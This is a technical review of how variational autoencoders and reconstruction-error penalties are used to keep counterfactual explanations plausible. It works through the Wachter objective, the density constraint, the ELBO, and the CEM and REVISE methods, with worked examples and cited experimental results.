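# Variational autoencoders as density constraints for counterfactual explanations

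## Counterfactual explanations, data density and variational autoencoders

A counterfactual explanation explains one decision by a machine-learning model by describing a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. In the usual example, an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was written with the European Union's data protection law in mind. Such an explanation doesn't describe the inside of the model, which may contain millions of interacting variables, but it can still help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it, or get a better result next time.

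Researchers call the applicant's actual record the factual input and the altered record the counterfactual. Recourse is a set of changes that a person could make to get a better decision. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired output, and plausible to the degree that it looks like it could occur in the real data. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues add proximity to the factual input and actionability, which means that the person can make the changes.

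A counterfactual can be plausible without being actionable, though the two are easy to confuse. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) give the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is refused a United States visa. A student with the same record and another birthplace is plausible, but nobody can change their birthplace. Conversely, a series of feasible steps can leave someone in a state that hardly anyone occupies, where the model cannot classify with confidence. In this literature, variational autoencoders are used to make counterfactuals plausible.

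### The nearest input that changes the decision

Let $x$ be the factual input, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from the target $y'$, and the second penalizes distance from the original input. If $x'$ misses the target at all, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so the inner maximum rules out that point. The solution is therefore the closest input that hits the target. In practice, the search solves for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, then repeats with larger values until the output is close enough to $y'$. It starts from several random points because the problem can have many local minima.

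For the distance they suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$ over the dataset. A feature that varies widely across the population is cheap to move. The absolute values, where one might have expected squares, tend to leave most features untouched, which makes the explanation short.

The objective contains no information about what real inputs look like, so the search can return unrealistic ones. In one test, the three researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0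 or 1, the search returned unrealistic grade-point averages instead, including −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

They could repair this case with the weighted distance and the restriction on race, which together left the grades unchanged and moved the exam score to believable values. On a second dataset, about diabetes, they also limited every variable to the range seen in training. Such limits would rule out the example that *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) uses to make the same complaint, in which applicants are told they would have got the loan if their age had been −10.

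Caps limit one feature at a time, however, so they miss many inputs whose values are possible individually but not together. Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, ran the Wachter search on German credit records, which store housing as three columns (rents, owns, lives for free). Exactly one column should hold a 1. For an applicant who owned a home, the search set "owns" to 0 and the other two to 1, which describes someone who pays rent and also lives for free. Each value is valid by itself. A programmer could add a rule to prevent this too, but nobody has rules for which combinations of age, debt and savings occur among real applicants.

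For images, even the legal range helps little, since almost any arrangement of grey values is a legal picture. Wachter and colleagues point out that their objective is nearly the one that computer-vision researchers use to build adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier assign it to a different class. Antorán and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a handwritten digit about which a classifier is uncertain. Changing the image in the direction to which the uncertainty is most sensitive produces a noisy-looking image that the classifier labels confidently. The result is valid and close to the original, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the digit. Wachter and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much for a solution as being close.

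### The ideal constraint

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, write the remedy as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x')=y' \;\text{ and }\; p(x')>\gamma .$$

Here $p$ is the probability density of the population from which the inputs come, and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The second condition is the density constraint, which limits the search for the nearest input with the desired output to inputs that are common enough. As $\gamma$ rises, fewer inputs qualify, so the nearest admissible counterfactual either stays the same or moves further from the original input. $\gamma$ therefore controls the trade-off between plausibility and proximity.

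Unlike a probability, a density depends on the units of the data. If a bank switches from recording income in pounds to recording it in pence, every density falls by a factor of a hundred, so a value of $\gamma$ is meaningful only in comparison with the densities of real records. Replacing income with its logarithm can also change which of two applicants counts as rarer. A search that respects the constraint requires $p(x')$ at points that nobody has observed, so $p$ must be learned from a finite list of past cases.

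### Near the manifold, or where data are dense

Karimi and colleagues group the plausibility conditions in the literature into three kinds. The first requires each feature to stay within its permitted values, the second requires the counterfactual to be likely under the data distribution, and the third requires it to be a real record or resemble a typical one. They describe the second, the density condition, in terms of both likely states and closeness to the data manifold. These are two different conditions that many papers conflate.

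The manifold hypothesis, as stated in the survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024), is that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Pixel values drawn at random would practically never form a natural photograph, but there is always a way to deform a photograph slightly and still have one. Studies estimate that image datasets use orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than each image has pixels. The survey's measurements come from images and physics data, so it would be rash to assume without checking that the hypothesis also holds for a loan form with a dozen fields, many of them categories.

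A point's closeness to that surface does not determine how dense the data are there. Suppose records with two features scatter around a large circle with a little Gaussian noise, and one arc of the circle is a hundred times as crowded as the opposite arc. A point exactly on the circle in the empty arc is on the manifold but has low density. A point beside the crowded arc, three standard deviations of the noise away from the circle, is off the manifold but has slightly higher density, because its distance from the circle lowers its density by a factor of about 90, while the first point's position in the empty arc lowers its density by a factor of 100. A test of closeness to the manifold would therefore accept only the first point, and a test of density would accept only the second.

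If the data lie exactly on the surface, with no noise at all, density in the ordinary sense breaks down. The surface has no volume, so a finite density there would integrate to zero. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) expresses such a distribution loosely as

$$p_0(x)=\delta_{\mathcal M}(x)\,\rho(x),$$

where $\delta_{\mathcal M}$ is zero off the manifold $\mathcal M$ and infinite on it, and $\rho$, the "internal density", says how thickly the data lie along it. This has an awkward consequence for the ideal constraint. Every point of the manifold where $\rho$ is above zero passes the test $p_0(x)>\gamma$, whatever the threshold, and every point off the manifold fails. The constraint then reduces to membership of the manifold, and the difference between a common applicant and a freakish one disappears from it. To keep that difference one must either put the threshold on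 $\rho$ or suppose some noise around the surface.

### How a variational autoencoder models the data

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns a distribution from examples. A VAE models how the data are generated. It first draws a latent code $z$, a short vector of numbers, from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network called the decoder then turns the code into a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ over inputs, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. For real-valued data, this distribution is typically a Gaussian with mean $g(z)$ and the same fixed variance $s^2$ in every direction.

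*Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) uses handwritten digits to explain the purpose of the code. If the left half of a character is the left half of a 5, the right half cannot belong to a 0, so it helps to choose the digit before choosing any pixel values. The code represents such choices, including slant and stroke width, and nobody has to specify in advance what each coordinate means. A sufficiently flexible network can transform Gaussian noise into almost any distribution. For example, Doersch shows that the function $g(z)=z/10+z/\lVert z\rVert$ turns a round cloud of points in the plane into a ring.

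The density that the model assigns to an input adds up every way of producing it:

$$p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

The density constraint requires the value of this integral, which has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network with even one nonlinear hidden layer. Estimating it by drawing many codes from the prior and averaging $p_\theta(x|z)$ works badly, as Doersch shows with images of 28 by 28 pixels. He compares an image of a 2 with a malformed figure that does not look much like a 2, and with a copy of the original shifted by half a pixel. The malformed figure is at a squared distance of 0.0387 from the original, and the shifted copy is at 0.2693. To keep the malformed figure from counting as a match, the variance $s^2$ must be so small that the shifted copy does not count either. Almost every code drawn from the prior then contributes practically nothing to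 the average, and it may take many thousands of draws to get one that comes close enough. Pixel error ranks these two images in the wrong order, which is also a problem for any method that uses it to measure realism.

The way out is to look only at codes that could have produced $x$. A second network, the encoder, takes an input and returns a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean $\mu(x)$ and a separate variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ for each coordinate of the code. It approximates the true posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution of codes given the input, which is as hard to compute as $p_\theta(x)$ itself. By Bayes' rule $p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z|x)$ for every code. Take logarithms, average over codes from the encoder, add and subtract $\log q(z|x)$, and the log-density splits in two:

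$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathcal L(x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\bigr).$$

The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. Nobody can compute it here, since it contains the true posterior. The first part is therefore a lower bound on the log-density, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, and it is computable:

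$$\mathcal L(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x|z)\bigr]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term of the evidence lower bound measures reconstruction. To compute it, we encode $x$, sample a code, decode it and compare the result with $x$. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance $s^2$, this term is the negative squared error divided by $2s^2$, plus a constant. The second term subtracts the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes for $x$ and the prior. For a Gaussian encoder with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$ and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence equals $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$, which is smallest when the encoder's distribution matches the prior. The two terms conflict because good reconstruction needs different codes for different inputs, while the divergence is lowest when all inputs share one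 distribution of codes.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO over the dataset, rather than $\log p_\theta(x)$ itself. The ELBO is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, and the gap between them can vary from input to input. A plain autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it is trained on reconstruction error and has no prior, so it does not define a density.

A conditional VAE takes an extra variable $c$ as input and learns the distribution of $x$ given $c$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) conditions latent-variable models on context in the same way. For recourse, $c$ can hold the features that a person cannot change, such as age, so that the search varies only the other features.

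### Penalty or search space

A counterfactual method might use two things from a trained VAE, which correspond roughly to the two ideas of plausibility above. One is the decoder range, the set of points $g(z)$ that the decoder can output. If the code has fewer coordinates than the input, this set is a lower-dimensional surface that serves as the model's version of the data manifold. The other is the density $p_\theta(x)$, which spreads the decoder's noise around that surface and is positive everywhere. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) notes that this full-dimensional density directly contradicts the manifold hypothesis, although many people train VAEs on data they believe satisfies it.

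The methods put the model to work in one of two places. Some use it as a penalty on candidates. The search still moves through the space of inputs, and the objective gains a term $r(x')$ that grows as the autoencoder finds the candidate less familiar:

$$\min_{x'}\; \ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr)+d(x,x')+\beta\,r(x').$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss for missing the desired output and $\beta$ is a weight. The contrastive explanations method (CEM) uses this approach, with reconstruction error as $r$. The candidate can lie anywhere, even far from all data, if improvements in the other terms outweigh the penalty.

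Others use the model as the space in which they look for candidates. They search over codes and decode the winner:

$$\min_{z}\; \ell\bigl(f(g(z)),y'\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,g(z)\bigr),\qquad x'=g(z).$$

REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, has this form. C-CHVAE also searches among codes, for tabular data, and CLUE does so for inputs on which a model is uncertain, replacing $\ell$ with the uncertainty. Counterfactuals found this way always lie in the decoder's range, but the objective does not distinguish common points from rare ones within it. Joshi and colleagues start from the condition $p(x)>\gamma$ and describe the step to their working objective as "approximating the constraint as regularization", but the regulariser that remains is the distance to the factual input, so the objective no longer contains $\gamma$ or $p$.

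The prior does not reliably make up for this. Kirilenko and colleagues warn that the optimisation can carry $z$ outside the prior, and the objective above contains no term to prevent this. Even a probable code can produce an input in a sparse region. In Doersch's ring, a code at distance $r$ from the origin maps to radius $1+r/10$. The prior is highest at the origin, but codes near it map to the inner edge of the ring, where the points are sparsest, because the function stretches a tiny disc of codes around the whole inner circumference. The ring is densest near radius 1.1. The density of a code is therefore a separate quantity from the density of the input it produces, although this function is a toy and a trained decoder may behave better.

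Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. One view is that the autoencoder is enough. Antorán and colleagues write that the generative model "constrains CLUE's search space to the data manifold", and Joshi and colleagues describe their search in similar terms. If the decoder has learned to produce only realistic inputs, there is no need to check its outputs further by computing a density.

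The second view is that plausibility requires a density that can be computed exactly. Shao and Kersting argue that VAEs are too intractable for an explicit density constraint, so methods built on them optimise a proxy that does not reliably lead to dense regions. They replace the VAE with a sum-product network, a model built from weighted sums and products of simple distributions, which computes its own density exactly in time proportional to its size. That density may still differ from the population's, as with any model.

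Shao and Kersting also remark in passing that training by maximum likelihood does not necessarily give good latent codes, a point that belongs to a third view. Someone who takes this as the main problem would keep the autoencoder and repair its latent space, so that nearby codes decode to similar inputs and the search stays out of regions that no real input occupies. The second and third views both concern flaws in the VAE, but computing $p(x)$ exactly and repairing the latent space are separate tasks, and doing one would not accomplish the other.

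## Penalising reconstruction error: the contrastive explanations method (CEM)

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the contrastive explanations method (CEM), which explains a classification by both the features an input has and those it lacks. The method borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means an absent symptom that helps a doctor make a diagnosis. For example, a doctor may diagnose flu in a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever partly because the patient lacks the chills and sputum that might have suggested pneumonia. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that would change the predicted class if added to the input. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features already in the input that would produce the same class without the rest. In a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive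 is part of the digit's strokes, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

The input with its pertinent negative added is a kind of counterfactual, and *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. However, CEM's version is unusual in that it can only add features and accepts any class other than the original. For one medium-risk invoice that Dhurandhar and colleagues tested, the pertinent negative was the vendor's presence on a list of forbidden parties, which would have made the risk high. This explains why the rating isn't worse, but doesn't show the vendor how to improve it.

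### The objective and how CEM minimises it

Let $x$ be the factual input, $t$ its predicted class, $\delta$ the addition and $x'=x+\delta$ the result. The autoencoder's reconstruction of $x'$ is $\mathrm{AE}(x')$. To find a pertinent negative, CEM solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f_\kappa(x')+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x'-\mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\delta$ may only brighten pixels if the input is a greyscale digit. Here $\gamma$ is a weight and has nothing to do with the density threshold in $p(x')>\gamma$. With $s_i$ for the classifier's score for class $i$, the loss that drives the change of class is

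$$f_\kappa(x')=\max\Bigl\{s_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x'),\;-\kappa\Bigr\}.$$

This loss is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It becomes negative when another class scores higher than the original, and stops falling once that class leads by the margin $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ therefore gives a more confident change of class.

The two middle terms of the objective form an elastic net. The absolute values push most entries of $\delta$ to exactly zero, and the squares heavily penalise large changes to single pixels. The last term is the reconstruction error, which is meant to keep $x'$ close to the data manifold.

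For a pertinent positive, Dhurandhar and colleagues reverse the difference of scores and apply the autoencoder to the retained fragment $\delta$ alone. An autoencoder trained on whole digits has to reconstruct part of a digit, so the penalty probably favours larger fragments.

CEM minimises the objective with projected FISTA, a gradient method for problems that contain absolute values. Each iteration takes a gradient step on all the terms except $\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1$, then moves every entry of $\delta$ towards zero by $\beta$, stopping at zero. With $\beta=0.1$, a change of 0.08 becomes 0 and a change of 0.3 becomes 0.2. Finally, the algorithm clips $\delta$ to the permitted range and adds momentum from the previous step. CEM runs 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of $c$, starting at 0.1 and multiplying by ten whenever a run fails to change the class.

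CEM returns the iterate with the smallest elastic-net value among those that change the class. Reconstruction error influences the path of the search but not this final choice, so CEM can return an iterate that the autoencoder reconstructs much worse than another that also changes the class.

### A plain autoencoder, used on one dataset of three

The original CEM uses a convolutional autoencoder, which compresses a 28 by 28 pixel digit to a map of 14 by 14 numbers and has no prior. Later papers often wrongly describe it as a VAE. Shao and Kersting write of "an auxiliary VAE", and *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) lists CEM among the VAE-based methods. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) describes it correctly.

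The confusion may come from a follow-up by largely the same team, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen et al., 2019), which extended CEM to colour images. In these images, no pixel value clearly marks the absence of a feature, so brightening a pixel doesn't always add something. The follow-up therefore perturbed images on a manifold learned by a generative model. For photographs of skin lesions, that model was a VAE. The original CEM instead used a plain autoencoder, which defines no density, so its penalty did not approximate $\log p(x')$.

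The autoencoder is also optional. Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero when no accurate one is available, and they used an autoencoder for only one of their three datasets, the MNIST handwritten digits. On MNIST, they compared a few examples by eye with $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=100$. They found the explanations without the autoencoder "quite convincing" and those with it clearer in many cases. For example, the horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9 became more pronounced, and when a 0 turned into an 8, the two loops were closer in size.

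The quantitative test measured only validity. Adding the pertinent negative changed the class every time on all three datasets, including the two where CEM ran without an autoencoder. CEM's selection rule nearly guarantees this result.

The second dataset held millions of invoices that a company had labelled by risk of fraud. The team left out the autoencoder because they judged every permitted combination of feature values to be reasonable. Experts who reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, so that judgement may have been sound for this dataset. But a reasonable combination can still be very rare, and the density constraint is meant to avoid rare combinations.

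The third consisted of brain scans from 147 people with autism and 146 without, each represented by a 200 by 200 table of correlations between brain regions. The team had too few scans to train an autoencoder on inputs of that size. This is a general difficulty for the approach, since the search has the most room to stray from the data when inputs are large and examples are few, which is also when an autoencoder is hardest to train.

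### A test of the penalty by itself

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, measured what the autoencoder term contributes. They generated 1,500 counterfactual digits with CEM's loss and 1,500 without the autoencoder term, keeping $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=100$. To judge the results, they trained a separate autoencoder on each class of digit and divided the reconstruction error of the new class's autoencoder by that of the original class's. A ratio above 1 means that the counterfactual still resembles its original class more than its new one.

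The penalty lowered the average ratio from 1.56 to 1.36, but the ratio should be below 1. In one example, the counterfactual for a 5 was classified as a 3 but still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a 5. The reconstruction error was low because the image was close to real digits, though not to real 3s. The ratio also somewhat favours the penalty, since both are based on reconstruction error. Counterfactuals from both versions of the loss did poorly in a separate statistical test that compared them with real digits of the predicted class.

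The penalty also affected which class the search ended in. In a larger sample, 26% of the counterfactuals were classified as 8s without the penalty (1,398 of 5,375), compared with 52% with it (2,819 of 5,377). The autoencoder may therefore change the answer a user gets when asking why a digit isn't something else, even if the classifier stays the same.

To fix this, Van Looveren and Klaise add a term that pulls the candidate's code towards the average code of nearby examples from another class. This lowered the ratio to 1.16, or to 1.21 when they also kept the reconstruction penalty. *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023) keeps the penalty but trains the autoencoder jointly with a classifier, so that it reflects the target class too.

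The weight on the penalty also matters when comparing methods. Shao and Kersting's counterfactual digits were denser than CEM's, but they ran CEM on MNIST with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=1$. Relative to the sparsity term, this gives the autoencoder a ten-thousandth of the weight that Dhurandhar and colleagues gave it, so the comparison hardly tests the penalty at its original strength.

### Advantages of a penalty in input space

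CEM's design still has advantages. It changes the input directly instead of searching through latent codes, so a pixel with $\delta=0$ keeps its value, and $\beta$ directly controls how many pixels change. A method that decodes a latent code returns the decoder's version of the whole input, which usually differs a little everywhere, even in places irrelevant to the decision. Rules such as "only add" or "leave age alone" are also easier to impose on $\delta$ than on a latent code. With CEM, an unusual applicant can keep their unusual features even if the decoder could never produce them.

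In *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) call Van Looveren and Klaise's version "very promising", but also a heuristic. The weighted sum doesn't guarantee that the result is plausible, or even valid, and users have to tune the weights extensively. They also need a good autoencoder, and the optimisation is non-convex, so it can stop at a poor local solution. Better tuning and more data could ease most of these problems, but wouldn't settle whether a low reconstruction error means a high density.

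### What reconstruction error measures

Suppose that each record has two features that are almost always equal, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data then lie close to the diagonal. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can do well by projecting every point onto the diagonal, which replaces both features with their average. Its squared error is

$$\lVert x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\rVert^2=\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

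The point $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with an error of $0.25+0.25=0.5$. The point $(100,100)$ is unchanged, so its error is 0, although it is a hundred standard deviations from the mean in both features and no data lie near it.

The reconstruction error depends only on the distance from the line, so it is again a test of closeness to the manifold, with the added defect that the learned manifold continues far beyond the data. The error also cannot be the negative logarithm of any density, because such a density would be equally high along the whole of an infinite line and its integral would be infinite.

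*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders have points of zero reconstruction error arbitrarily far from all the training data. Networks with the common ReLU units can behave similarly. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network acts like a linear one, at least for some distance.

They also found the problem in a convolutional autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers. One code decoded to an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed real digit. Whether this happened depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and regions of low error sometimes appeared in one pass through the training data and vanished in the next.

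CEM has some protection against remote points, because the elastic net makes them expensive. Sparse regions close to the factual input are a more serious concern, and a result in Alain and Bengio (2012), *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, explains why. They consider an autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ from its inputs. With enough capacity and data, its reconstruction satisfies

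$$\mathrm{AE}(x)-x\approx\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\rVert^2\approx\sigma^4\,\lVert\nabla\log p(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The error thus reflects how steeply the log-density changes at $x$, not how high the density is. It is close to zero at a peak of the density, but also at the bottom of a valley between two peaks.

If a single feature's values form two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at $-3$ and $3$, the slope of the log density is zero at the midpoint, 0, and so is the approximate error. At 4 the slope is $-1$ and the error is $\sigma^4$, although the density is about 27 times as high as at the midpoint. If each cluster is a class, a search for the smallest change that switches the class would also tend to stop at the midpoint. Bouman and Heskes saw something similar in an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s. A mixture of the two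 digits had an error of 0.022, while every real digit had an error of at least 1.61.

Alain and Bengio expect their analysis to hold for regularised autoencoders in general. CEM's autoencoder is regularised only by its narrow middle layer, so the formula describes it roughly at best. Still, the review *Representation Learning* (2012) warns that "we cannot equate low reconstruction error with high estimated probability", and this seems right for CEM too.

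Turning reconstruction error into a density takes a different kind of training. Ordinary training lowers the error on real data but, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out, does not constrain it elsewhere. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) defines a probability model in which the error is the negative log-density up to a constant, and requires the total probability to be one. Training enforces this using samples from the model, which raises the error where the model assigns probability but real data do not occur.

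### What a VAE would add

Replacing CEM's autoencoder with a VAE would change little if the formula stayed the same. The penalty would still contain only the reconstruction error and omit the ELBO's other term, the KL divergence, which reflects much of what a VAE learns about how common an input is.

In the diagonal example, reconstruction error can be lower at a point where the density is also much lower. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance 2 along the diagonal and 0.02 across it. The best linear VAE with a one-number code reconstructs $(10,10)$ as $(9.9,\,9.9)$, because its encoder pulls codes slightly towards the prior's mean. The squared error is 0.02, about 25 times smaller than the error of about 0.5 for $(1,0)$. But the KL term is about 51 for $(10,10)$ and 2 for $(1,0)$, so the ELBO is about 37 lower for $(10,10)$. In this linear case the ELBO equals the log-density exactly,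 so the density at $(1,0)$ is more than $10^{16}$ times the density at $(10,10)$.

Penalising the candidate's negative ELBO instead of its reconstruction error would therefore improve CEM. With a nonlinear decoder, the gap between the ELBO and the log-density could still distort comparisons between candidates. Unless the selection rule also changed, CEM would still return the sparsest iterate that changes the class, whatever its ELBO.

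## Searching the latent space for a changed decision: REVISE and C-CHVAE

Unlike CEM, REVISE searches only among the outputs of a decoder. Joshi and colleagues set out to find the nearest input that gets the desired decision, coded as 1, and satisfies $p(x')>\gamma$, but the objective that their algorithm works with is

$$\min_{z}\,\min_{\lambda}\; \ell\bigl(f(g(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x,g(z)\bigr).$$

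The condition requiring the desired decision becomes a loss, and the distance, previously the quantity to minimise, becomes the regulariser. The density condition now requires only that $x'$ be an output of the decoder $g$.

One usually turns a constraint into a regulariser by adding a penalty for breaking it. Here the penalty could be $\mu\max\{0,\;\log\gamma-\log p(g(z))\}$, which is zero when the candidate's density is at least $\gamma$ and grows as the density falls below $\gamma$. The ELBO could stand in for $\log p$. REVISE has no such term, and its only weight, $\lambda$, trades the decision against the distance, so users can't ask for a counterfactual with higher density.

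The minimum over $\lambda$ is also odd. Distance is never negative, so the smallest $\lambda$ always gives the smallest total, and the formula taken literally removes the distance term. In practice, Joshi and colleagues fix $\lambda$ during each search and choose its value by cross-validation.

### Gradient steps through the decoder

Joshi and colleagues train a VAE on the same records as the classifier, without the labels. To advise a person, REVISE encodes their record $x$ as a code $z_0$ and then updates the code by gradient descent on the objective. After each step it decodes the code and runs the classifier on the result. It stops when the decoded record gets the desired decision, and lists every feature in which this record differs from the original.

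The route through the decoder changes which directions the search can take. Let $v$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoded record, and let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each feature of $g(z)$ changes with each coordinate of $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\top}v$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the record by approximately

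$$-\eta\,JJ^{\top}v,$$

whereas a search among inputs would change it by $-\eta v$. The extra factor removes every change that the decoder cannot make.

Suppose again that two features are almost always equal and the decoder is $g(z)=(z,z)$. If only the first feature raises the classifier's score, then $v=(-1,0)$, and a search over inputs raises that feature alone. For this decoder $JJ^{\top}v=(-1,-1)$, so REVISE raises both features equally. If the features were income and savings, the counterfactual would raise the applicant's savings along with income, even though nobody wrote a rule linking the two.

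*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which still uses REVISE to generate counterfactuals, covers searches over inputs and over latent codes with one objective over $g(z)$. Here $g$ is the identity function for a search over inputs and the decoder for REVISE. The paper describes $g$ as invertible, but a VAE's decoder isn't invertible when the code has fewer dimensions than the record. Most records then have no code that reproduces them exactly, which affects the advice REVISE gives.

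The search starts at a real person's latent code and stops as soon as the decision flips, so it usually moves only a short distance for someone close to the decision boundary. Both features probably also help to keep the result plausible, but neither checks density. For someone far from the boundary, the search may have to move a long way through the latent space.

### What REVISE advises a credit client

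Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on clients whom a classifier expected to default on their credit in the following month. The records mix amounts, counts and categories, so they used HI-VAE, a VAE for mixed data. The rival was a method by Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), which uses integer programming to find the cheapest change for a linear classifier and has no model of the data. For one client, the methods gave this advice (rounded, with a dash for no change):

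| Feature | Original | Ustun and colleagues | REVISE, linear classifier | REVISE, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent payment | 80 | 6,010 | 28 | 0 |
| Largest payment in six months | 110 | – | 100 | 17 |
| Most recent bill | 2,050 | – | 1,768 | 2,060 |
| Largest bill in six months | 2,240 | – | 3,461 | 1,549 |
| Months of high spending | 6 | – | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Months overdue | 12 | – | 1.05 | 0.4 |

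The competing method also changes the client's marital status to "other". Joshi and colleagues call such large jumps in single features unrealistic. The payment of 6,010 is also inconsistent with the largest payment in six months, which is still listed as 110. REVISE spreads smaller changes over more features. However, it lowers the most recent payment in both versions, which makes little sense as advice for someone at risk of default. It also cuts the months overdue from 12 to about 1, although a client can't undo months that have already passed.

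For the neural network, REVISE also proposes a largest bill of 1,549 and a most recent bill of 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out. HI-VAE gives each feature its own distribution once the latent code is fixed, and nothing forces the largest bill to be at least as large as the most recent one. They suggest searching over inputs directly, where such rules can be imposed, and keeping the manifold as a regulariser, citing the rival method CEM as an example.

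REVISE can also make large changes. For another client, it raised the latest payment from 0 to 6,210 for the neural network, while the integer program raised it to 5,760 for the linear classifier.

With the linear classifier, REVISE changed a median of nine features per client, compared with two in the competing method's sparsest solutions. Many of these changes probably come from the decoder and have little to do with the decision. When Joshi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 10, the average distance between the first and last latent codes rose from 0.007 to 0.48, yet the average distance between the original and final records stayed between 3,607 and 3,608. Since moving about seventy times as far in latent space barely changed the distance between records, nearly all of that distance was probably encoding and decoding error, present before the search began.

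REVISE compares the final record with the original $x$ rather than with its reconstruction $g(z_0)$, so reconstruction errors appear in the advice as changes for the client to make. Adding only the difference $g(z)-g(z_0)$ to $x$ would avoid this, but the result would no longer be an output of the decoder, and the method has no other constraint on plausibility.

A later benchmark, *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), supports this reading. It counted unnecessary changes by setting features back to their original values one at a time and checking whether the new decision still held. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes, REVISE made 8.65 unnecessary changes per person when it explained a neural network, compared with 0.53 for DiCE, which searches among inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues think imprecise reconstruction is the likely reason methods like REVISE change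 so many features.

The approach looks better on images. Joshi and colleagues trained a VAE on photographs of celebrities and used REVISE to explain two classifiers of hair colour. One was trained on a biased set in which every black-haired person was male and every blond person female. REVISE turned black hair blond and blond hair black, and a separate classifier predicted the gender of the resulting faces. The predicted gender switched in 43% of cases for the biased classifier and 17% for the other.

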